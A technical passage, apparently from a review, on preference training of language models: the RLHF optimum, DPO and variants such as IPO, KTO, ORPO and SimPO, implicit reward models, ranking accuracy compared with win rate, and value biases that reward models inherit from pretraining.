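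In one of their comparisons, reward models that used a sum of token log-probabilities as the score predicted held-out preferences less accurately than models trained to output an unrestricted number, even though both had the same data and starting model. Measuring log-probabilities relative to a reference model lowered accuracy further. A sum of token log-probabilities thus seems poorly suited to scoring preferences even after training for that purpose, which makes the weak results of untrained likelihoods less surprising.

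### How much RLHF adds to a base model

For problems with checkable answers, much of the benefit of reinforcement learning may already be available from the base model. Karan and Du support this with their own power sampling results and with earlier evidence that base models overtake their trained versions when each gets many attempts. Researchers still disagree about whether such training only strengthens abilities the base model already has. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) proves that when the reward checks only the final outcome, improving substantially on the base model can, in the worst case, take exponentially many reward queries.

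The formula for π* suggests why rare answers are a problem. Suppose a good answer has a probability of 10⁻³⁰ under the reference model, and a mediocre one has a probability of one half. At β = 0.1, the good answer needs a reward about 6.8 points higher to be equally likely under π*. Training would also have to sample the good answer before rewarding it, which would almost never happen.

These results don't carry over easily to human preferences. A proof checker can find the one correct proof among 256 attempts, but finding the one excellent essay among 256 requires a way to judge essays, and base models' likelihoods were close to chance at choosing between plausible answers. RLHF learns preferences from human comparisons and then trains the model on them, so no separate scorer is needed at each request.

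The closest comparisons are the URIAL results, in which prompted base models trailed the newer tuned models by a wide margin. But that margin reflects everything developers did after pretraining, including fine-tuning on example answers, so RLHF's share could be much smaller. A cleaner experiment would use the same set of human comparisons both to train a base model with RLHF and to select among the answers that model gives without fine-tuning.

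Preference training remains part of standard practice. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, places it between fine-tuning on examples and reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check. According to the guide, the weakness of preference tuning is that its judge is itself a model and can be fooled. Dymetman notes that some recent work on reasoning drops the KL penalty because it seems too conservative for long chains of thought. With β = 0, the objective no longer refers to the reference model, so there is no longer reason to expect the trained model to approximate a conditioned version of that model.

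## Comparison with direct preference optimisation and its successors

DPO has the same optimum as RLHF, but it expresses the reward through the language model's own probabilities. Among standard training methods, it is therefore the closest to using likelihood as a preference score.

### Deriving the loss

The derivation starts from the optimum of the RLHF objective, π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x). RLHF takes the reward as given and looks for the model. Rafailov and colleagues instead solve the equation for the reward:

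r(x, y) = β log( π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x)

Nobody can compute Z(x), but it cancels in the Bradley–Terry model, which needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. With w for the preferred answer and l for the rejected one:

P(w preferred to l) = sigmoid( β log( π*(w | x) / π_ref(w | x) ) − β log( π*(l | x) / π_ref(l | x) ) )

Every probability on the right is one that a language model can compute for a given answer. DPO puts the model in training, π, in the place of π* and adjusts its weights to make the recorded human choices as probable as possible. This means minimising the average over all pairs of

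loss = −log sigmoid( β log( π(w | x) / π_ref(w | x) ) − β log( π(l | x) / π_ref(l | x) ) )

In the malaria example, the log-odds of the CDC answer over the non-answer start at −1.10. Suppose training with β = 0.1 raises them to 8.90. The change is 10 nats, which makes the reward gap 1. The formula then predicts that 73% of people choose the CDC answer, and the loss on this pair falls from 0.69 to 0.31. With β fixed, the reward gap and the loss depend only on the change in log-odds. They would be the same if the log-odds had risen from −30 to −20, even though the model would still assign the non-answer a far higher probability.

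DPO weights each pair in a training step by the probability that the current implicit reward assigns to the wrong choice. This weight is 0.5 before training, 0.27 at a reward gap of 1 and 0.007 at a gap of 5, so pairs that the model has already fitted soon have little effect on training. Rafailov and colleagues found that a model could degenerate without this weighting.

### Why an untrained model has no implicit reward

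At the start of DPO training, the model and its reference are the same network, so the ratio of their probabilities is 1 for every answer. The implicit reward is proportional to the logarithm of that ratio, so it is zero for the CDC answer, the non-answer and nonsense alike. Pretraining affects how the network generalises from the preference pairs, but the reward doesn't distinguish between answers until the network has been trained on those pairs.

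"Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model" refers to Rafailov and colleagues' proof that, under mild assumptions, every reward function implies the same preferences as the implicit reward of some language model relative to a given reference model. Training a language model directly on preference data therefore doesn't restrict which preferences it can express. The proof does not establish which preferences a pretrained model has learned.

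The reference model is seldom a base model. If no model fine-tuned on example answers is available, Rafailov and colleagues first train a model to imitate the preferred answers and use it as the reference.

A base model would have a non-zero implicit reward relative to some other reference, but the result depends heavily on the choice of reference. Suppose the reference picks every token uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 100,000, so that each token has a log-probability of about −11.5. If the base model averages −2 per token, each token adds an average of 9.5 nats to the log-ratio. A 100-token answer then scores about 950 and a 10-token answer about 95, so the reward would mostly measure length. Dropping the reference leaves the raw log-probability, which ranks answers as the endogenous reward does.

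### What later methods do with likelihood

Researchers have proposed many variants of DPO. Some keep the log-ratio to a reference model and change the loss. Others score answers by the trained model's likelihood alone.

Identity preference optimisation (IPO), which Azar and colleagues introduced in 2023, addresses a weakness in DPO's treatment of unanimous preferences. As *SLIME* (2026) explains, DPO and RLHF both correspond to maximising the log-odds of winning a comparison. Raising the chance of winning from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3 to the log-odds, slightly more than raising it from 50% to 90%. If every rater prefers the same answer, the ideal reward gap is infinite, and the KL penalty no longer holds the model back. This situation is common in practice, because a pair with only one rater always looks unanimous. IPO replaces the log-odds with the plain probability, which leads to a squared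 loss:

IPO loss = ( log-ratio of w − log-ratio of l − 1/(2τ) )²

Each log-ratio compares the trained model with the reference. With τ = 0.1, training targets a difference of 5 nats between the log-ratios and penalises larger differences.

*KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) trains on single answers that someone has marked as desirable or undesirable, rather than on pairs, so its data record approval directly. It is named after Kahneman and Tversky, the psychologists whose prospect theory holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. In KTO, an answer's gain is its log-ratio to the reference model, which starts at zero for every answer, as in DPO. The reference point is the average log-ratio over the model's answers, which is a KL divergence. Training is meant to put desirable answers above this point and undesirable ones below it.

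Ethayarajh and colleagues report that KTO matched or beat DPO in models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, even when they split each preference pair into two separate examples. KTO still matched DPO after they discarded up to 90% of the desirable examples. When the pretrained model was good enough, KTO worked without first fine-tuning it on example answers, whereas DPO always needed that step for its best results. This suggests that a strong base model can already write acceptable answers and mainly needs to learn which ones to favour.

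The experiments also included a fine-tuning version of conditional training. DPO did at least as well at every model size, but the differences between the two families of methods were significant only at 13 billion parameters and above.

ORPO removes the reference model. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, began with an experiment on imitation. They fine-tuned the base model OPT-350M on only the preferred answers from HH-RLHF and tracked the log-probabilities of both answers. The rejected answers became more probable too, because they resemble the preferred ones in topic and format and nothing in the loss counts against them. ORPO therefore adds a penalty to ordinary fine-tuning:

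ORPO loss = −log p(w) − λ log sigmoid( log-odds of w − log-odds of l )

Here p is the exponential of the average log-probability per token, and the odds are p/(1 − p). If p is 0.5 for the preferred answer and 0.4 for the rejected one, their odds are 1 and 0.67, and the sigmoid of the log odds ratio is 0.6. These are the odds for a typical token, not the odds that the model will write the whole answer.

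Hong and colleagues used this loss to train the base Llama 2 7B in a single stage. The resulting model won 9.4% of comparisons with GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2, while Meta's chat version of the same size won 5.0%. Their attempt to train Llama 2 with DPO produced answers they could not evaluate, so their results are weak evidence of how the two methods compare.

SimPO comes closest to training the raw score itself. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, use the average log-probability per token as the reward and require the preferred answer to win by a margin γ:

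SimPO loss = −log sigmoid( β × [average log-probability of w − average log-probability of l] − γ )

SimPO's recommended settings are a β of 2 to 2.5 and a γ of 0.5 to 1.5. With β = 2 and γ = 1, the preferred answer must lead by 0.5 nats per token before the sigmoid reaches one half. The base Qwen2.5-7B had a mean lead of only 0.20 on RewardBench, so even on those fairly easy pairs, SimPO would require a much larger difference than pretraining provides.

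Meng and colleagues argue that the average log-probability is close to what guides generation, while DPO's log-ratio is not. This is debatable, since ordinary sampling follows the total probability. But in nearly half of the training pairs that DPO's implicit reward ranked correctly, they found that the preferred answer had a lower average log-probability than the rejected one.

Length normalisation matters most to SimPO's success. Models trained from Mistral 7B won 21.5% of length-adjusted comparisons on AlpacaEval 2 with the full method, 16.8% without the margin and 11.9% without length normalisation. Without it, the model wrote long, repetitive text. Training has to raise the probability of long sequences in general to make a long preferred answer beat a short rejected one on total log-probability. DPO's log-ratio partly avoids this problem because the reference model's log-probability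 also falls with length.

SimPO has no KL penalty. Meng and colleagues found that the model stayed fairly close to its starting point anyway. They attribute this to a low learning rate, varied data and the robustness of large models. They acknowledge that the model could in principle reach a low loss while its text deteriorates.

Two methods from 2026 bring back some of what SimPO removed. *IRPO* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fixed margin with one for each pair of answers. It trains a classifier d to tell preferred answers from rejected ones, then sets the required difference in total log-probability to the log-odds of d for the preferred answer minus those for the rejected one. If d gives the preferred answer a probability of 0.8 and the rejected one 0.3, the required difference is 2.2 nats. Researchers no longer have to tune γ, but the classifier is effectively a reward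 model.

The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 from the comparison by Jang and colleagues. The IRPO figures are for its length-normalised version.

| Method | Score for an answer | Reference model | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | None | None | 7.5% | 22.9% |
| DPO | Log-ratio | Yes | 15.1% | 39.0% |
| IPO | Log-ratio, with a target gap | Yes | 11.5% | 35.9% |
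| KTO | Log-ratio, against an average | Yes | 12.3% | 31.0% |
| ORPO | Log-odds per token, plus imitation | No | 15.1% | 27.0% |
| SimPO | Average log-probability, with a fixed margin | No | 21.8% | 43.5% |
| IRPO | Average log-probability, with a learned margin | No | 17.8% | 41.3% |

The two methods that train the average log-probability against a margin did best in both columns. Per-token likelihood can therefore encode a lot about preferences after training for that purpose. However, other models supplied the preference labels, and GPT-4 Turbo judged the answers. Human votes on the Chatbot Arena offer some support, as SimPO training moved Google's Gemma 2 9B from 36th to 25th place.

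The other recent method uses the reference model in the opposite way from DPO. In *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation*, Najafi and Fyshe (2026) add the reference model's log-probability to an answer's score instead of subtracting it. If s is the score, which also includes the trained model's log-probability, their code computes

loss = −log( exp(s_w) + exp(s_l) ) − log sigmoid(s_w − s_l)

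The second logarithm equals s_w − log( exp(s_w) + exp(s_l) ), so the whole expression reduces to −s_w. Training can change only one part of s_w, the log-probability of the preferred answer. The loss as printed therefore amounts to ordinary fine-tuning on preferred answers, and neither the rejected answers nor β affects it. Najafi and Fyshe report that their method is unusually stable when β varies, and they attribute this mainly to how they normalise scores. A simpler explanation is that β has no effect on the printed loss. Their win rates, which were competitive with those of DPO and SimPO, then suggest that a model can learn to write better answers without any training on how to rank them.

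### How much of the original ranking survives

If preference training made likelihood agree with human choices, tuned models would rank preference pairs well. Chen and colleagues tested four tuned models on AlpacaFarm and calculated how accurate each could have been if training had reached its optimum. These ideal accuracies are medians over a range of β values.

| Tuned model | Average: actual | Average: ideal | Total: actual | Total: ideal |
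|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B DPO | 54% | 98% | 42% | 99% |
| Tülu 2 DPO 7B | 53% | 97% | 42% | 99% |
| Gemma 7B IT | 54% | 73% | 40% | 93% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 53% | 97% | 40% | 99% |

These models rank the pairs about as well as the untuned Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. Preference training seems to have barely improved how well their likelihoods predict which of two given answers people prefer.

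The ideal figures come from a formula that follows directly from the RLHF optimum. Let α be the share of raters who prefer an answer. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the reward gap is the logarithm of α/(1 − α), so perfect training with either RLHF or DPO gives

new odds = reference odds × ( α / (1 − α) )^(1/β)

Suppose 80% of raters prefer one answer to another, but the reference model gives the preferred answer one-tenth the probability of the rejected one. At β = 1, the tuned model's odds in favour of the preferred answer are 0.1 × 4, or 0.4, so it still ranks the pair wrongly. At β = 0.1, the odds are 0.1 × 4¹⁰, or about 105,000, so it ranks the pair correctly. The ranking becomes correct once β falls below about 0.6.

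Real answers can start much further apart in log-probability, especially when it is summed over all tokens. With α = 0.8 and β = 0.1, perfect training shifts the log-odds by 13.9 nats. If the reference model favours the rejected answer by 20 nats, the perfectly trained model still favours it by 6.1 nats.

The ideal accuracies are probably too optimistic, though. The formula gives infinite odds for a unanimous pair, so Chen and colleagues replaced α = 1 with a number slightly below 1. But a small panel can easily be unanimous by chance. If 80% of people prefer an answer, four random raters will all prefer it 41% of the time. Treating such a pair as nearly certain makes its ranking look much easier to correct than it is.

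### Why training seldom reverses a ranking

Accuracy could be the same before and after training even if the model corrected many pairs, as long as it made as many new errors. To check for this, Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on HH-RLHF, using three random seeds for each, and followed individual training pairs. In the Pythia run they describe in detail, the loss fell steadily, but mostly because the model became more confident about pairs it already ranked correctly. When the loss on held-out data reached its minimum, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly. It corrected many more only after the model had begun to overfit.

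The loss function explains this. Let c be the number of nats by which the reference model favours the rejected answer. The trained model ranks the pair correctly only once it has made up this difference, at which point the reward gap is βc. Chen and colleagues express this as a condition on the loss:

the ranking is correct if and only if loss ≤ −log sigmoid(βc)

| Reference model's error, c | Loss needed at β = 0.1 | Weight on the pair at that point |
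|---|---|---|
| 0 nats | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 10 nats | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 50 nats | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| 100 nats | 0.00005 | 0.00005 |

To reverse an error of 50 nats, training must continue long after the implicit reward favours the right answer by more than 99 to 1. By then the pair has almost no influence on the weights. Chen and colleagues found that the hardest pairs were much longer than the easy ones, as expected, since differences in total log-probability tend to grow with length.

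DPO can succeed and still leave a pair ranked in the wrong order. In the pair that starts 20 nats apart, perfect training leaves the likelihoods in the wrong order, but the implicit reward predicts the 80–20 vote exactly. Likelihood still reflects length and common wording, while the log-ratio measures only what changed in training. The log-ratio is therefore the better preference score for a DPO-trained model, although computing it requires keeping the reference model. Chen and colleagues emphasise ranking accuracy because users receive answers sampled from the trained model, not from the ratio.

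### Ranking accuracy and win rate

Win rate is the share of comparisons in which judges prefer a model's answer to a competitor's. Chen and colleagues measured it for Pythia 2.8B during DPO training, with GPT-4 judging 500 answers. At first, win rate and ranking accuracy rose together. As the weights moved further from the reference model, accuracy kept rising while win rate fell. The loss on test data was still improving, so ordinary overfitting does not explain the drop. Chen and colleagues suggest that widening the reward gaps too far damages the model's ability to write, which it acquired mainly in pretraining.

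The two measures can diverge because they cover different answers. Zhang and Ranganath (2025) point out in *Preference learning made easy* that ranking accuracy uses a fixed set of pairs, and the model may almost never write the answers in them. Suppose a model gives a good answer a probability of 0.20, a mediocre one 0.30 and a terrible one 0.50, and the data contain only the good and mediocre answers. If training changes these probabilities to 0.10, 0.05 and 0.85, the model ranks the pair correctly but writes the terrible answer 85% of the time.

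DPO can make both the preferred and rejected answers less probable because its loss depends only on the gap between their log-ratios. Suppose the preferred answer's log-probability falls from −60 to −70 and the rejected answer's falls from −58 to −80. The loss decreases and the ranking becomes correct, but the probability that both answers lost must have moved to other text, and DPO's loss doesn't limit how bad that text can be.

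Zhang and Ranganath prove that some form of win rate is the only evaluation that accounts for both people's preferences and how often the model writes each answer. A lower DPO loss does not guarantee a higher win rate, so they recommend measuring win rate during training and using it to decide when to stop. They also found that methods that optimise win rate directly, including RLHF, do worse in practice than in theory because the optimisation is difficult.

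In *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) found that neither a higher likelihood for preferred answers nor a wider gap between preferred and rejected ones consistently improved performance, and very wide gaps often made it worse. They trained instruction-tuned models with 7 and 35 billion parameters using DPO, IPO and a related loss, then used a reward model to compare the results with answers from other chatbots. Models with a higher likelihood had better factual recall, while those with a slightly lower one gave more varied answers and did better on new requests.

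Shi and colleagues identify two warning signs that likelihood has fallen too far. One is that the ten or so most likely tokens at each position lose probability to the rest, which makes the text more random. The other is that entropy falls among those top tokens, which can mean that words people did not prefer are coming to dominate. A researcher can monitor both without collecting more human judgements.

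Meng and colleagues found a similar pattern with SimPO. Raising the margin γ kept improving reward accuracy on held-out pairs, but the win rate rose and then fell. A developer who selects a training run by reward accuracy may therefore choose a model that writes worse answers.

### Why implicit rewards generalise worse

An implicit reward can judge answers, but it tends to be less accurate than an ordinary (explicit) reward model. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared the two in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, using the same starting models, data and loss. The explicit model computes a reward from the network's hidden representation of the prompt and answer, which is the list of numbers the network normally uses to predict the next token. The implicit model uses the log-ratio. The table shows average ranking accuracy for six instruction-tuned models.

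| Training data | Test | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (chat) | Similar pairs | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback (chat) | Paraphrased or translated answers | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback (chat) | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | Similar pairs | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Other mathematics pairs | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

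The implicit reward did worse when the meaning of the answers stayed close to the training data but the wording changed. In a smaller experiment, Razin and colleagues wrote four replies that agree with a statement and four that disagree, then trained both kinds of reward model to prefer agreement. Both ranked the original replies perfectly. On paraphrases of those replies, the explicit reward was still perfect, while the implicit one was right only about 2% of the time.

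An accuracy of 2% is much worse than guessing, so the implicit reward model must have learned something that reverses the order. Razin and colleagues attribute this to how a single training step affects other answers. In an explicit reward model, raising the reward of one answer also raises the reward of answers with similar hidden representations. In an implicit one, the effect depends on the exact tokens. If training makes "Yes" more probable as the first word of a reply, it must take probability from other possible first words, including likely ones such as "Sure". Surface form competition therefore also arises during training, where it can lower the reward for a paraphrase because it means the same thing.

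The result can also be proved in a simplified setting. If answers are one token long and the hidden representations stay fixed, an implicit reward model never exceeds 50% accuracy on tokens absent from its training data. An explicit reward model can generalise to those tokens if the representations separate good answers from bad.

In the experiment with paraphrased replies, a direction fitted to the base models' representations of the original replies pointed the right way for about 97% of the paraphrased pairs. Pretraining had therefore organised the replies by meaning, even though the token probabilities did not reflect this. The finding fits the latent-knowledge claim, but agreement with a statement is a much simpler property than helpfulness, and the researchers needed labels to find the direction.

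Razin and colleagues reject a rival explanation, that an implicit reward model is at a disadvantage because it must learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. They trained Pythia 1B on graphs in which some route visits every point once and returns to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but finding one is believed to be hard. The implicit reward model identified correct routes in 99.3% of new pairs, slightly more than the explicit one, but generated no correct routes, which shows that a model can learn to judge answers without learning to write them. This result concerns the accuracy of reward models, so Swamy and colleagues could still be right to attribute RLHF's advantage over DPO to judging being easier than writing.

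The results on mathematics and code were reversed for models trained on chat, with the implicit reward leading by 10 points. Razin and colleagues do not establish why. A researcher choosing between the two kinds of reward should test both on the type of question they plan to use the reward for.

### What reward models inherit from pretraining

Any two models define an implicit reward, even if neither is an earlier version of the other, because one of them is always the optimum of RLHF from the other for some reward. Christian, Thompson and colleagues use this fact in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) to compare Meta's Llama models with Google's Gemma models.

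They began with ten leading reward models built on Llama or Gemma, and used them to score every token in the vocabulary as a reply to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama-based models gave relatively high ranks to words about agency, such as "success" and "capability", while the Gemma-based models favoured words about communion, such as "love" and "friends". Among the ten highest-scoring tokens, the Gemma group averaged five about communion and none about agency, while the Llama group averaged 3.7 about communion and 2.3 about agency.

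The same difference appears in the log-probabilities of the pretrained Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, and it reverses when the prompt asks for the worst thing instead of the greatest. If Gemma gave "love" a higher probability only because the word was more common in its training text, it should do so for both prompts. The reversal suggests that these base models' likelihoods contain something like an evaluation.

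To find the largest differences without choosing the words in advance, Christian and colleagues needed a modified implicit reward. A raw log-ratio can be huge for tokens that neither model would ever write. They therefore weight it by the average of the two probabilities, p and q:

weighted score = ½ (p + q) × (log q − log p)

A junk token with a probability of 10⁻¹² in one model and 10⁻⁹ in the other has a log-ratio of 6.9 but a weighted score of almost zero. A word whose probability rises from 0.1 to 0.4 has a smaller log-ratio, 1.4, but a much larger weighted score, 0.35.

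Under the reward that would turn the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B into the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B, "Freedom" scored highest of all tokens and "Love" scored second lowest, above only a formatting symbol. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of tuned models from the two families, and the gap generally grew with model size.

This reward describes how two models differ, but not which is closer to human preferences, because no people rated the words. Two base models with different rankings cannot both match the same group of people, so pretrained likelihoods cannot simply be a copy of what people in general prefer. The tests are also limited to one-word replies, which leave little room for qualification.

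Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from the tuned Llama and Gemma models, using identical preference data and settings. In a run on about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two reward models was widest at the start and stopped narrowing about a third of the way through. In runs with different amounts of data, removing most of the gap took roughly 100,000 pairs. In another experiment, the same amount of data did not close the gap between reward models built on Qwen and those built on Llama or Gemma.

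Outside developers had trained another pair of reward models on more than 630,000 preferences, and a large gap remained. They chose a method that preserved the original model's ability to generate text, which may also have preserved its biases. Developers who choose a base model for a reward model are therefore choosing some of its values, and a few thousand human comparisons are unlikely to override them.
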